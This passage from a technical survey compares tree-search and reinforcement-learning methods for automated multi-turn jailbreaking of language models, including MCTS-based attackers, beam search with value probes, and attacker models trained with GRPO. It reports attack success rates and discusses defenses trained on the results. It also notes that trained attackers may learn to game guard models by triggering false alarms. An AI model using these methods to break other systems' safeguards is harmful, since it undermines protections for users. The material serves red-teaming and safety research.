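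DeepSeek V3.1 was also the main judge and one of the targets. To check its labels, Young had Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, label a sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them. DeepSeek flagged 74 conversations that Llama Guard passed, and Llama Guard flagged 32 that DeepSeek passed, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

Tempest's attack still worked on many models from late 2025. But the study did not test a single branch, restarts or a version without sharing, so it does not show which part of the method was responsible.

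### Separating the tree from the scores

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) ran a more recent experiment with better controls. Their beam search over conversations kept four branches at each turn and tried two new messages per branch for twelve turns, producing 96 target replies per run. They looked for 18 kinds of bad behavior, including sycophancy and blackmail, in three sizes of Gemma 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was always the attacker, and unlike Tempest, the search had no pool of shared clues.

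One version of the search chose its four survivors at random. It had the same tree as the others but no useful scores, so it shows what the tree contributes by itself. The baseline was Petri, whose attacker follows one conversation and decides when to roll back. Jao and Lampinen stopped each Petri run once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search.

The other versions ranked branches by how likely they were to lead to the behavior later, whereas Tempest's running sum counts only what a branch has already achieved. In a conversation without branches, the value of turn t is V_t = r_t + 0.9 × V_{t+1}, where r_t is the judge's score for that turn, from 0 to 1. If the first four replies score 0 and the fifth and final reply scores 1, the first turn has a value of 0.9^4, or about 0.66, while Tempest's sum after that turn would be 0.

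Future scores are unknown during the search, so they must be predicted. One version used forecasts from Claude Opus 4.8. Two others used a *value probe*, a linear formula that estimates the value from the target's internal activations. Jao and Lampinen fitted the probes to earlier conversations whose later scores were known. Where those conversations branched, they fitted one probe to the average value of the continuations and the other to the highest.

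The table gives the highest judge score in each run, averaged over the 18 behaviors.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, average-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, highest-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

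Most of the improvement over Petri came from the tree. Even with survivors chosen at random, it raised the score by 0.15 on the two larger models and by 0.24 on the smallest. Choosing survivors with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. The Claude forecasts added a similar amount on the two smaller models, but only 0.04 on the largest, with a margin of error of 0.07.

The probes also took much less compute than the forecasts, which needed 288 extra calls to Claude per run. They require access to the target's activations, so an outside tester can't use them on a model available only through an interface. But a tester doesn't need a record of the target's own failures, because probes fitted to conversations with the 4B model worked about as well on the two larger Gemma 3 models as probes fitted to those models' own conversations. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, they scored 0.79, compared with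 0.68 for random selection.

The outcome measure may favor the tree. It takes the highest score from anywhere in the run, so a method that produces many different replies has an advantage, and the judge's occasional overestimates can inflate the result. The experiment also compares the tree with one long conversation rather than several short ones. The same 96 replies would have been enough for eight separate twelve-turn conversations, but none of the five methods used restarts.

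## How does Monte Carlo tree search spend its queries on a conversation?

Beam search works through a conversation tree one level at a time and never returns to a conversation it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go and chess, keeps all its stored conversation states and chooses one to continue from before each new attempt. It makes more attempts on branches that have led to failures by the target model, but still makes a few on branches it has rarely tried.

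Tempest judges an unfinished conversation by adding up its scores so far, while Jao and Lampinen's probes predict its later scores. Plain MCTS instead plays the conversation forward to its end and checks whether the target failed. This *rollout* avoids having to guess how promising an unfinished conversation is, but it requires more queries to the target.

### One simulation, four phases

MCTS repeats a cycle of four phases. Researchers usually call one pass through the cycle a *simulation*, which is confusingly also the name of the third phase. With the museum's riddle chatbot, a pass might go like this:

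1. **Selection.** The search starts at the root and follows stored branches downward, using a formula to choose among the children of each node. It might choose a chat about riddles and then the proposal of a game. The chatbot's replies to those messages are already in the tree, so this phase sends no queries.
2. **Expansion.** Where the stored path ends, the attacker writes a new message, the chatbot replies, and the search stores the result as a new node. This takes one target query.
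3. **Simulation.** This is the rollout. The attacker and the chatbot continue from the new node until the judge finds a failure or the conversation reaches its turn limit. The search normally keeps only the result.
4. **Backpropagation.** The search passes the result back up to the root. Each node on the path gains one visit and, if the chatbot revealed the answer, one success.

After many passes, dividing a node's successes by its visits gives an estimate of how often conversations through it end in a failure. The estimate is very rough at first, since a single visit can only give 0% or 100%.

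Reusing stored replies works best if the target would give the same reply again, and both MCTS attackers described below set the target's temperature to zero.

### Choosing the next branch

The usual selection formula is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees", which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, write it for conversations as

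UCT(c_{t−1}, a_t) = Q(c_{t−1}, a_t) / N(c_{t−1}, a_t) + λ √( ln N(c_{t−1}) / N(c_{t−1}, a_t) )

Here c_{t−1} is the conversation state before turn t, and a_t is an action the attacker could take next. Q(c_{t−1}, a_t) is the total reward from all simulations that took this action in this state, and N(c_{t−1}, a_t) is the number of those simulations. N(c_{t−1}) counts all simulations that passed through the state, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is a constant the tester sets.

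The first term is the action's success rate so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while it tries others. Suppose a state has 20 visits, λ is 0.5, and the attacker has tried three actions:

| Next message | Successes | Visits | Success rate | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
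| Proposes a game | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Asks for the answer | 0 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search next selects proposing a game, although asking for a hint has the better record. If the next two games both fail, the value of proposing a game falls to about 0.48. The search then switches to asking for the answer outright, which has never worked but now has the highest value, at 0.51.

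The result depends heavily on λ. With the same counts, a λ below about 0.18 would send the search back to asking for a hint, and a λ above about 0.89 would send it straight to the direct request. Yan and colleagues don't report the λ they used.

### The price of a rollout

Adding a node takes one target query, and in a conversation of at most T turns, a rollout from turn t takes up to T − t more. With a limit of five turns, a new node and its rollout take up to five queries at turn one and up to two at turn four. One hundred simulations can take 500 queries if they all branch off at the first turn and none ends early. The five-turn beam search with three messages per branch and a width of five needed only 57.

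Each rollout also returns very little information. If 2% of rollouts make a robust target fail, there is a 55% chance that the first 30 all return zero. In that case, the search has used up to 150 queries without showing which branch is better.

MUSE, RedTreez and the search in *LLaVAShield* deal with this problem differently. RedTreez, the tree-based attacker in *RedTWIZ*, is not strictly MCTS, since it passes results up a tree but uses neither UCT nor rollouts. The search in *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that read images as well as text.

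| | MUSE | LLaVAShield search | RedTreez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options at each turn | Actions from three families | Two free-form messages, with or without images | Sets of strategies |
| Choice of branch | UCT | PUCT, a variant of UCT | Highest past success rate |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25 | 0 or 1 |
| Turns per conversation | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Always 5 |
| Rollout | To the end | One turn | None |
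| Simulations per goal | Not stated | Up to 30 | One tree for all goals |

### MUSE: a reward only for success

Before the search begins, MUSE's attacker builds a list of possible actions for the goal. Some move the conversation to related topics, some split the goal into smaller questions, and some place it in a scenario. Yan and colleagues' instructions call for five of the first kind and five to eight of the second, so a state has at least ten possible next actions before counting the scenarios.

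After each turn, MUSE copies the conversation, adds the original goal as the next message, and has GPT-4o rate the target's answer from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe). GPT-4o rates this answer, not the target's latest reply in the original conversation. A rating below 5 counts as a success and gives a reward of 1. On 500 replies labelled by three people, this cutoff agreed with the human labels 88.8% of the time.

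The extra question doubles the cost. Every turn now takes two target queries, so 100 simulations of five turns can take 1,000.

The table gives HarmBench success rates for MUSE, ActorAttack (the stronger of the two multi-turn baselines), and the goal sent as a single message.

| Target | Goal sent alone | ActorAttack | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.0% | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.5% | 13.0% | 44.5% |
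| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5% | 57.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 19.5% | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.0% |

The success-rate term in UCT can't have contributed to these results. Each goal has its own tree, and one success is enough for the goal to count. Until that first success, every reward is 0, so the success-rate term is 0 for every action and UCT picks the action with the fewest visits. The search therefore spreads its attempts evenly, like a series of restarts that share some opening turns and avoid repeating each other. Counts like those in the riddle example appear only if the search continues after a success, which is useful for collecting training data but can't raise the ASR.

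The reported call counts also suggest that most successes came early. Successful attacks took an average of 5.2 model calls on Llama 3 70B, 6.0 on Qwen2.5 7B and 7.5 on GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues don't define a model call, and a single turn needs at least four (one to the attacker, two to the target and one to the judge). Even if they counted only one call per turn, the average success on these three models came in the first or second conversation. Llama 3 8B took 12.1 calls and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 26.1, so the search may have mattered more on those two models.

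The list of actions probably contributes more to MUSE's performance than the tree search does. Removing any one of the three families of actions lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35.8% to about 30%. Yan and colleagues did not try the same actions in random order, a test that would have shown how much the tree search adds.

MUSE also used a different attacker model from the baselines. Its attacker was Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, which lacks the usual safety training, while the baselines used GPT-4o, which may be less willing to write attacks. When Yan and colleagues gave MUSE a smaller uncensored attacker, its success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 22.2% to 15.4% on JailbreakBench. That was still about twice ActorAttack's 7.0%.

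### LLaVAShield: graded scores and short rollouts

A graded reward can guide the search before the first success. In the LLaVAShield search, GPT-4o reads all of the target's replies so far, without the attacker's messages, and scores the overall risk from 1 to 5. The reward is that score rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the riddle chatbot gives away a small hint, the search can already favor that branch.

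Huang and colleagues replace UCT with a version of PUCT, the selection rule that AlphaGo used. For a node u with parent v, their formula is

PUCT(u) = (1 − β) Q(u)/N(u) + β B(u) + a P(u) √N(v) / (1 + N(u))

Q(u) is the total reward from simulations through u, and N(u) and N(v) are the numbers of visits to u and its parent v. B(u) is the best score anywhere below u, and P(u) is the score of u itself, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the best score counts relative to the average reward, and the parameter a sets the strength of exploration. In AlphaGo, P came from a neural network that predicted good moves.

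Including the best score makes sense for red-teaming, where a tester may need only one failure. Suppose β and a are both 0.5, the parent has 9 visits, and two children both have P = 0.25. The first has 5 visits, an average reward of 0.40 and a best score of 0.50. The second has 4 visits, an average reward of 0.25 and a best score of 0.75. Their PUCT values are 0.51 and 0.58, so the search continues with the second child, which has come closer to a failure despite its lower average.

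The formula can work against conversations that start slowly. A harmless opening usually gets a harmless reply, which scores 1. If Huang and colleagues rescale P the same way as the reward, P is then 0 and the exploration bonus disappears, however rarely the search has visited the node. If the rollout also scores 1, all three terms are 0. The search then won't return to that node while its sibling has any positive value, so it has in effect pruned the branch after one visit.

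Short rollouts keep the number of queries down. Each of the 30 simulations adds one new turn and then rolls out one more, for 60 target queries in total. (The pseudocode compares the turn number with the rollout length, so as written the rollout would never start, but the text clearly describes an extra turn.) The attacker can rewrite a refused message up to three times, so the search would use 240 queries if the target refused everything.

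With two children per node, 30 new nodes exactly fill the first four levels of the tree. The search can reach turn ten only by neglecting most other branches. The 756 unsafe conversations that Huang and colleagues collected with this method had about four turns on average.

The evaluation covered seven targets and 60 goals. The attack succeeded on 52% of goals against GPT-5-mini, 74% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 93% and 100% against the other four. Some of the exact percentages aren't possible with 60 goals (73.77% is 45 out of 61), so the number of goals must have varied a little.

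Images made a modest difference. When Huang and colleagues sent the same messages again without the images, the average score fell by 0.375 points on the five-point scale.

With GPT-4o as the target, they also compared the tree with a "linear search", which follows a single line of conversation. The tree reached the top score on 46 of 60 goals, and the linear search on 28. The linear search ended with the lowest score on 21 goals, and the tree on none. This is better evidence for the tree than anything in *MUSE*, because both searches used the same attacker and evaluator.

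However, Huang and colleagues don't say that the two searches had the same budget. Three independent linear searches per goal could reach the top score on up to about 85% of goals, compared with 77% for the tree.

### RedTreez: one tree for many goals

RedTreez, the tree search in *RedTWIZ*, uses information from earlier goals. *RedTWIZ* was an entry in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where some teams built safe coding assistants and others attacked them. The tree alternates between attacker nodes, which each hold a set of strategies for one turn, and target nodes, which each hold a label for the kind of reply that followed, such as a refusal or one that contains code.

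The tree doesn't store the replies themselves, so the same branch can be useful for many goals. If the riddle chatbot tends to cooperate after a friendly opening, the tester can reuse that opening for next week's riddle.

RedTreez plays every conversation for five turns, even if the target fails earlier. After a failure, each node on the path up to that point gets credit, but at most once per conversation. While the tree is growing, the attacker first adds new strategies, then picks existing branches at random to see how they perform. For the actual attack, it always follows the branch with the highest success rate, which is equivalent to UCT with λ = 0. In the riddle example, it would keep asking for a hint. RedTreez also regularly removes branches whose success rate falls below a threshold.

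The team built the tree by attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, then used the same tree against other models. With DeepSeek V3 as the attacker, the success rate was 66% on Claude, 74% on Amazon Nova Pro, 79% on Llama 3.1 8B and 91% on Llama 3 70B. These rates aren't comparable with MUSE's, because all the goals involved malicious code or cyberattacks and the team used its own judges. The team didn't run the same attacker with randomly chosen strategies, so it's unclear how much the stored success rates helped.

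In the competition, the tree didn't transfer to every target. The team used a planner to divide its conversations among several attack methods with a UCT-style formula. In a trial run against Claude, the planner assigned 136 of 200 conversations to RedTreez, and 74% of them succeeded. In the second tournament, it assigned RedTreez only 8 of 1,000 conversations, and 2 succeeded. The team later found that the competing assistants often refused RedTreez's harmless first message, probably because its role-play style looked unfamiliar. The tree depends on a successful early exchange, so a refusal on turn one made most of its stored experience useless.

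### Estimating a value without a rollout

Another option is to have a model estimate how promising a node is. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look things up before they answer. The user sends one harmful request, and the tree branches over the agent's steps, which can be writing a search query, extracting evidence from the results or giving its answer. COMPASS therefore explores how an agent's own steps lead to a harmful answer, rather than how a user might persuade it to give one.

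Its selection formula is

UCT(s_{t−1}, a_t) = Q(x, s_{t−1}, a_t) + λ √( ln N(s_{t−1}) / N(s_{t−1}, a_t) )

Here x is the user's request, s_{t−1} is the record of the agent's earlier steps, and a_t is the step under consideration. The bonus is the same as before, but Q is now DeepSeek-V3.2's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the steps so far are to lead to a harmful answer. The estimate also takes into account how well the harmful purpose is hidden among innocent-looking searches.

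For a five-turn conversation, using an estimator instead of rollouts would reduce the maximum number of target queries in 100 simulations from 500 to 100. Each new node would need one target query and one estimator call, which would immediately give the node a graded value. The estimate can be wrong, whereas a rollout at least shows one real outcome.

Shen and colleagues compared COMPASS with unguided sampling and with MCTS without these estimates. They report that the estimates made exploration more efficient and produced better data for safety training.

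### Training defenses on the results

An MCTS tree can be useful for training even after the search has found a failure, because it stores a value for each turn as well as for the whole conversation. In the riddle example, a tester could see that the trouble usually starts when the chatbot agrees to a game, several turns before it reveals the answer.

Yan and colleagues used these values to train Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. They took the harmful replies at the end of successful attacks, along with replies at earlier turns where the ratio Q/N was high, and paired each with a safer version. (They give the threshold for a high ratio as 5. With rewards of 0 and 1, Q/N can't exceed 1, so this must be a mistake or refer to another scale.)

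Standard DPO cut MUSE's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 36.0% to 3.5%, and the turn-level method cut it to 1.5%, so the values from the tree added little on this model. The values helped more on Qwen2.5 7B, which Yan and colleagues trained on the same data from attacks on Llama. Standard DPO cut ActorAttack's success rate there from 57.0% to 38.5%, and the turn-level method cut it to 14.5%. MUSE still succeeded on 47.5% of goals, down from 78.5%.

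COMPASS applies the same idea to agents. Shen and colleagues looked for the first risky step in each harmful run and trained the agent to prefer a safer step at that point. They also corrected the later steps and the final answer. The share of harmful answers from an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 52.1% to 18.0%, averaged over three test sets. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 28.4% to 35.3%, probably because the training data also included 8,000 ordinary questions. Correcting only the final answer was less effective.

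Huang and colleagues left the target models unchanged and trained a separate moderation model, also called LLaVAShield. They trained it on their 756 unsafe conversations and on safe ones, most of them from a public dataset. On their own test set, it caught 92% of harmful user behavior with no false alarms, while GPT-5-mini caught 61%.

LLaVAShield's false-alarm rate was much higher on ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with AI models. It flagged the user's side in 15.1% of these conversations, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5-mini. The original test may have been too easy because its safe and unsafe conversations mostly came from different sources.

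The *RedTWIZ* team used conversations from its tests to train a better attacker, and does not report training a defense on them.

### When a larger budget makes the search worse

Running more simulations doesn't always lead to better choices, even though it should improve the estimates behind them. The evidence comes from mathematical reasoning, not red-teaming. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) used MCTS to help Llama 2 7B solve math problems, with each branch adding one line to the solution. Its baseline followed AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which selects branches with PUCT and uses a trained value network in place of rollouts.

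They compared it with a version that uses *sequential halving* at the root, which fixes the total number of simulations in advance and divides it equally among several rounds. The search drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 24 simulations and eight candidates, there are three rounds of eight simulations: eight candidates get one each, then four get two each, then two get four each. This version also adds random noise to the candidates' starting scores so that the search doesn't always favor the model's first choice.

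The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Game24 (making 24 from four numbers).

| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, sequential halving | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24, AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24, sequential halving | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

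On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search with the large budget did no better than best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few branches. It then chose its next step mainly by the number of visits, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. In a separate test, replacing sequential halving with PUCT lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

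Running a red-teaming search for longer can't lower its success rate, because the search keeps any failure it has already found. A mathematics search can show this kind of decline because it has to settle on one answer, and extra simulations can change that answer from correct to wrong. But a red-teaming search could still waste most of a larger budget on a few branches, especially with a rule like the one in LLaVAShield, where the best score in a branch never goes down.

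Sequential halving would limit that waste because it gives every opening at least one rollout, then gives the better half several more before the next cut. With eight openings and five-turn conversations, the 24 simulations above would take at most 120 target queries. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not try it on conversations, where one rollout per opening may be too few to tell a bad opening from an unlucky one.

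## What changes when the tree trains the attacker?

TAP, Tempest and MUSE build a new tree for every goal and every target. DialTree builds its trees while training the attacker, which practices on the conversations in them. Once trained, the attacker holds one conversation per goal, with no branching. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues describe the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*.

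### Growing trees for practice

DialTree's attacker is Llama 3.1 8B, which would normally refuse to write attacks. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 397 example conversations, which another model wrote by playing both sides. This supervised fine-tuning taught the attacker to cooperate and to write each turn in two parts, a private plan and the message that the target sees.

The attacker then practices on 500 goals against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that doesn't change during the practice. For each goal, the attacker writes four different openings, and the target answers each one. A guard model, which is a classifier for harmful content, checks every reply. If it flags a reply, that conversation ends and counts as a success for the attacker. The attacker writes four continuations of each remaining conversation, and the process repeats for up to five turns.

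DialTree prunes the tree at each turn with three rules:

1. **Valid format.** It drops a branch if the attacker left out the plan or the message.
2. **On topic.** A classifier estimates whether the attacker's message follows from the goal, contradicts it, or does neither. DialTree drops the branch if the estimated probability of a contradiction is above 10%.
3. **Fixed width.** If more than 32 branches remain, DialTree keeps 32 of them at random.

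The topic rule looks looser than TAP's filter. A question about how the museum chooses its riddles could well pass the topic rule, because it doesn't contradict the goal of getting the answer.

The random selection is the bigger departure from TAP and Tempest, which keep the branches with the highest scores. Dropping weak conversations makes sense in a search for failures, but an attacker in training also needs them because it learns by comparing them with successful ones.

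Five turns take at most 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 target queries per goal, which happens to equal TAP's maximum. This count assumes that the target answers every message before pruning, as the paper's text describes. The pseudocode checks format and topic first, which would save some queries. At most 32 conversations per goal go into the training step.

### Learning from a group of conversations

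Each conversation gets a reward of 1 if the guard model rates any of its turns above 0.5 for harmfulness, and 0 otherwise.

A training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each conversation with the others on the same goal. *SEMA*, which uses GRPO without a tree, writes the comparison as

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

R_i is the reward of conversation i, G is the number of conversations in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A_i is the *advantage* of conversation i. If 8 of 32 conversations succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 5.57. The update raises the probability of everything the attacker wrote in conversations with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. Rare successes therefore have a large effect, although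 GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model.

If all 32 conversations fail, the formula divides zero by zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) then sets the advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that goal. This is probably one reason to train against a weak target, since a robust one would produce many groups with no successes.

The update also discouraged the markers that separate the plan from the message, because about 60% of the conversations early in training had negative advantages and the update made everything in them less likely. Without a fix, nearly every conversation had a malformed turn within 40 training steps, and the reward fell to almost zero. Guo and colleagues solved this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever the advantage is negative.

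### Why siblings make a cleaner comparison

GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, regardless of which turn determined the outcome. Suppose the attacker practices on the museum's riddle chatbot in four two-turn conversations, and two succeed, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the four conversations are unrelated, training makes the openings of the two successes more likely and the openings of the two failures less likely, even if only the second message affected the outcome.

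Now suppose there are only two openings, with two continuations each, and one continuation of each opening succeeds. Each opening appears in one success and one failure, so its +1 and −1 cancel. The update then acts only on the second messages, where the siblings differ. If both successes came from the same opening, that opening would receive +2 and the other −2.

If n conversations pass through a message and a fraction s of them succeed, the message's advantages sum to n(s − p)/σ, where p is the success rate of the whole group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training therefore makes a shared message more likely if the conversations through it succeed more often than the group average. MCTS makes a similar comparison when it divides a node's successes by its visits.

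The cancellation is a by-product of siblings sharing turns, since DialTree doesn't calculate a separate advantage among them. It is only approximate because GRPO also divides by the length of each conversation. Siblings can also end differently by chance, because of variation in the target's reply or in a later turn. Other attackers, such as the one in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), assign credit to single turns more directly.

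The drawback of sharing is fewer openings, at most four for all the conversations on a goal, compared with 32 for 32 independent conversations. Guo and colleagues still found more variety with the tree. They measured how much the texts overlapped using Self-BLEU, where lower values mean more variety. It averaged 0.554 without branching, 0.221 with two branches per state, 0.160 with four and 0.269 with eight. It's odd that conversations with identical openings overlap less than separate ones. Perhaps the attacker trained without branching soon settled on one approach and repeated it.

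### Results on twelve targets

Guo and colleagues tested the trained attacker on 200 HarmBench goals that were not in its training data. It had one conversation of up to five turns per goal. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The average success rate over the 12 targets was 81.5%.

| Target | TAP | X-Teaming | Supervised start only | DialTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
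| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25.0% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 90.0% |
| o3-mini | 6.5% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.0% | 34.0% | 48.5% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4 | 22.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 71.0% |
| **Closed models, average** | 18.2% | 29.3% | 29.6% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 43.0% | 51.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.5% | 50.0% | 60.5% | 89.5% |
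| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.5% | 29.0% | 3.0% | 53.5% |
| **Open models, average** | 26.6% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 80.2% |

The attacker was trained only against a model with one billion parameters, so its results on much larger models are impressive. They are also more credible because the judge, GPT-4o, was not used in training. The guard model that supplied the rewards flagged 27% of harmless requests as harmful in one test, so the attacker could have learned to trigger false alarms. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of three human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on 132 replies).

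The baseline results warrant more caution. TAP's 20% on GPT-4o is far below the 94% in its original paper, which used different goals and a different scoring procedure. Zhang and colleagues warn that differences in success rates can reflect different amounts of search instead of better methods. More search at attack time can't explain DialTree's lead over TAP, because DialTree averaged 2.79 queries per goal and TAP sent about 40. But DialTree's average excludes the queries from training. It also covers only ten targets, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B, the two on which DialTree succeeded least often.

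### How much of the gain comes from the tree?

Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker on separate conversations instead of trees, with the same update and the same format and topic rules. This comparison used a smaller setup, with 200 practice goals and two branches per state. Over ten targets, the average success rate was 68.8% without the tree and 77.3% with it. After supervised training alone, the attacker averaged 43.9% on those targets. By this estimate, reinforcement learning without a tree added about 25 points, and the tree added another 8.5, roughly a quarter of the total gain.

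The tree's advantage didn't come from extra queries. With two branches per state, a five-turn tree takes at most 62 target queries (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) and ends in 32 conversations. Holding 32 separate five-turn conversations takes up to 160 queries.

The 8.5 points are uncertain because the comparison appears to rest on one training run of each kind. When Guo and colleagues repeated DialTree's training with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 3.0 points on GPT-4.1 mini to 10.8 on Grok 4. The tree did at least as well on all ten targets, but they aren't independent tests because one lucky training run could improve the results on all of them.

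The tree could also matter more in the full setup. On GPT-4o, DialTree succeeded on 86% of goals in the main run, which used 500 goals and four branches per state, but on only 51% with the same number of goals and two branches. There is no run without a tree at that scale, so the tree's share of the 81.5% is unknown.

Pruning made a bigger difference than the tree did. The table gives the average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, again in the smaller setup.

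| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| DialTree | 76.2% |
| Without the topic rule | 69.3% |
| Without the tree | 66.3% |
| Without the format rule | 65.5% |
| Without either rule | 51.2% |
| Supervised start only | 53.2% |

Without the format and topic rules, the attacker performed slightly worse after reinforcement learning than before it. The rules mostly keep bad examples out of the training data rather than steering a search toward failures, so their importance here is little evidence of whether pruning by score helps TAP or Tempest.

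Guo and colleagues write that their method can work with tree search during an attack, but they turned it off to limit the number of queries. They did test independent restarts, which raised the success rate on four targets from 85.1% with one conversation per goal to 98.6% with three and 99.5% with five. On Claude Sonnet 4, five conversations raised it from 71% to 96.5%. These results left very little room for tree search to improve the success rate on these goals, so a useful test would need harder targets.

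### Attackers trained without a tree

SEMA's attacker writes every message of a conversation in advance and never sees the target's replies. This makes practice simpler because the attacker only has to explore its own messages, not all the ways a target might answer them. During training, the practice target answers the whole script, and a judge scores its final reply. The reward is

R = ½ × Alignment × (Risk + Detail)

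with all three scores between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original goal. It multiplies the other two, so a harmful and detailed answer to the wrong question earns nothing. This does some of the work of DialTree's topic rule. When the reward only required the target not to refuse, the attacker learned to ask completely harmless questions. The target never refused, and the success rate was zero.

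SEMA-Auto adds the ability to read replies and decide when to stop. Feng and colleagues found that within one or two updates of reinforcement learning alone, the attacker either always stopped or never did. They fixed this by teaching the decision separately, with the correct answer as a label. DialTree had a similar problem with malformed turns, since a reward for successful attacks can weaken other skills the attacker needs.

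| Attacker | Tree in training | Reads replies | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | Yes | Yes | 86.0% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| SEMA-Auto | No | Yes | 80.5% | 90.6% | 77.4% |
| SEMA | No | No | 62.9% | 80.5% | 73.0% |

All the figures are for one attempt per goal on HarmBench, and the two SEMA rows come from Feng and colleagues. They used 159 of the goals, a different judge and a different practice target (Llama 3.1 8B), and they counted only the final reply. The small differences between DialTree and SEMA-Auto therefore mean little, but SEMA-Auto's results show that an attacker can reach roughly this level without practicing on a tree.

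Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained an attacker that reads replies, and gave it a separate reward for each turn. Their attacker, based on Qwen2.5 14B, succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1, compared with 84.5% for a SEMA attacker of the same size. Their attacker was trained against GPT-4.1, which may have given it an advantage. It also led SEMA by 9 to 10.5 points on three models it had not seen in training.

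Rewards for single turns undervalue openings that only help the attack later, much as the scores in the LLaVAShield search do. Comparing siblings avoids this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly compensate with a second reward, for which a judge reads all the attacker's messages as a series. They also report that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches during training. This is a serious weakness in a testing tool, since an attacker that relies on one approach can have a high success rate and still miss most kinds of failure.

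Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, use *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, which splits the attacker's job between two models. One reads the conversation and picks an approach for the next turn, and the other writes the message. The first learns from a prediction of how the rest of the conversation will go:

Q = R(reply) − R(message) + γV(next state)

R is a guard model's estimate of how harmful a text is, V is the predicted value of continuing from the next state, and γ is a discount factor. A strategy scores well if an innocent-looking message draws a harmful reply, or if the message leads to a state from which a later turn can draw one. Jao and Lampinen predict a similar value with probes, but they use it to choose branches during the attack.

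The message writer gets word-level feedback. After the target replies, the method masks single words and pairs of words in the attacker's message and measures how much the reward changes. During training, the writer also drafts several messages and usually sends the one with the highest predicted value. The drafts form a tree of depth one, and the rejected ones use no target queries.

Against GPT-5.4 mini, with the full history in view, this attacker succeeded on 41.0% of HarmBench goals within five turns, compared with 20.0% for the best of the seven baselines. Training only the message writer, without the strategy level, cut the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 95.0% to 35.0% in conversations of up to 30 turns. The hierarchy thus made a much larger difference here than the tree did in DialTree. The same guard model seems to have both provided the reward and judged success, so some of the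 successes may be false alarms that the attacker learned to trigger.

### Paying once or paying for every goal

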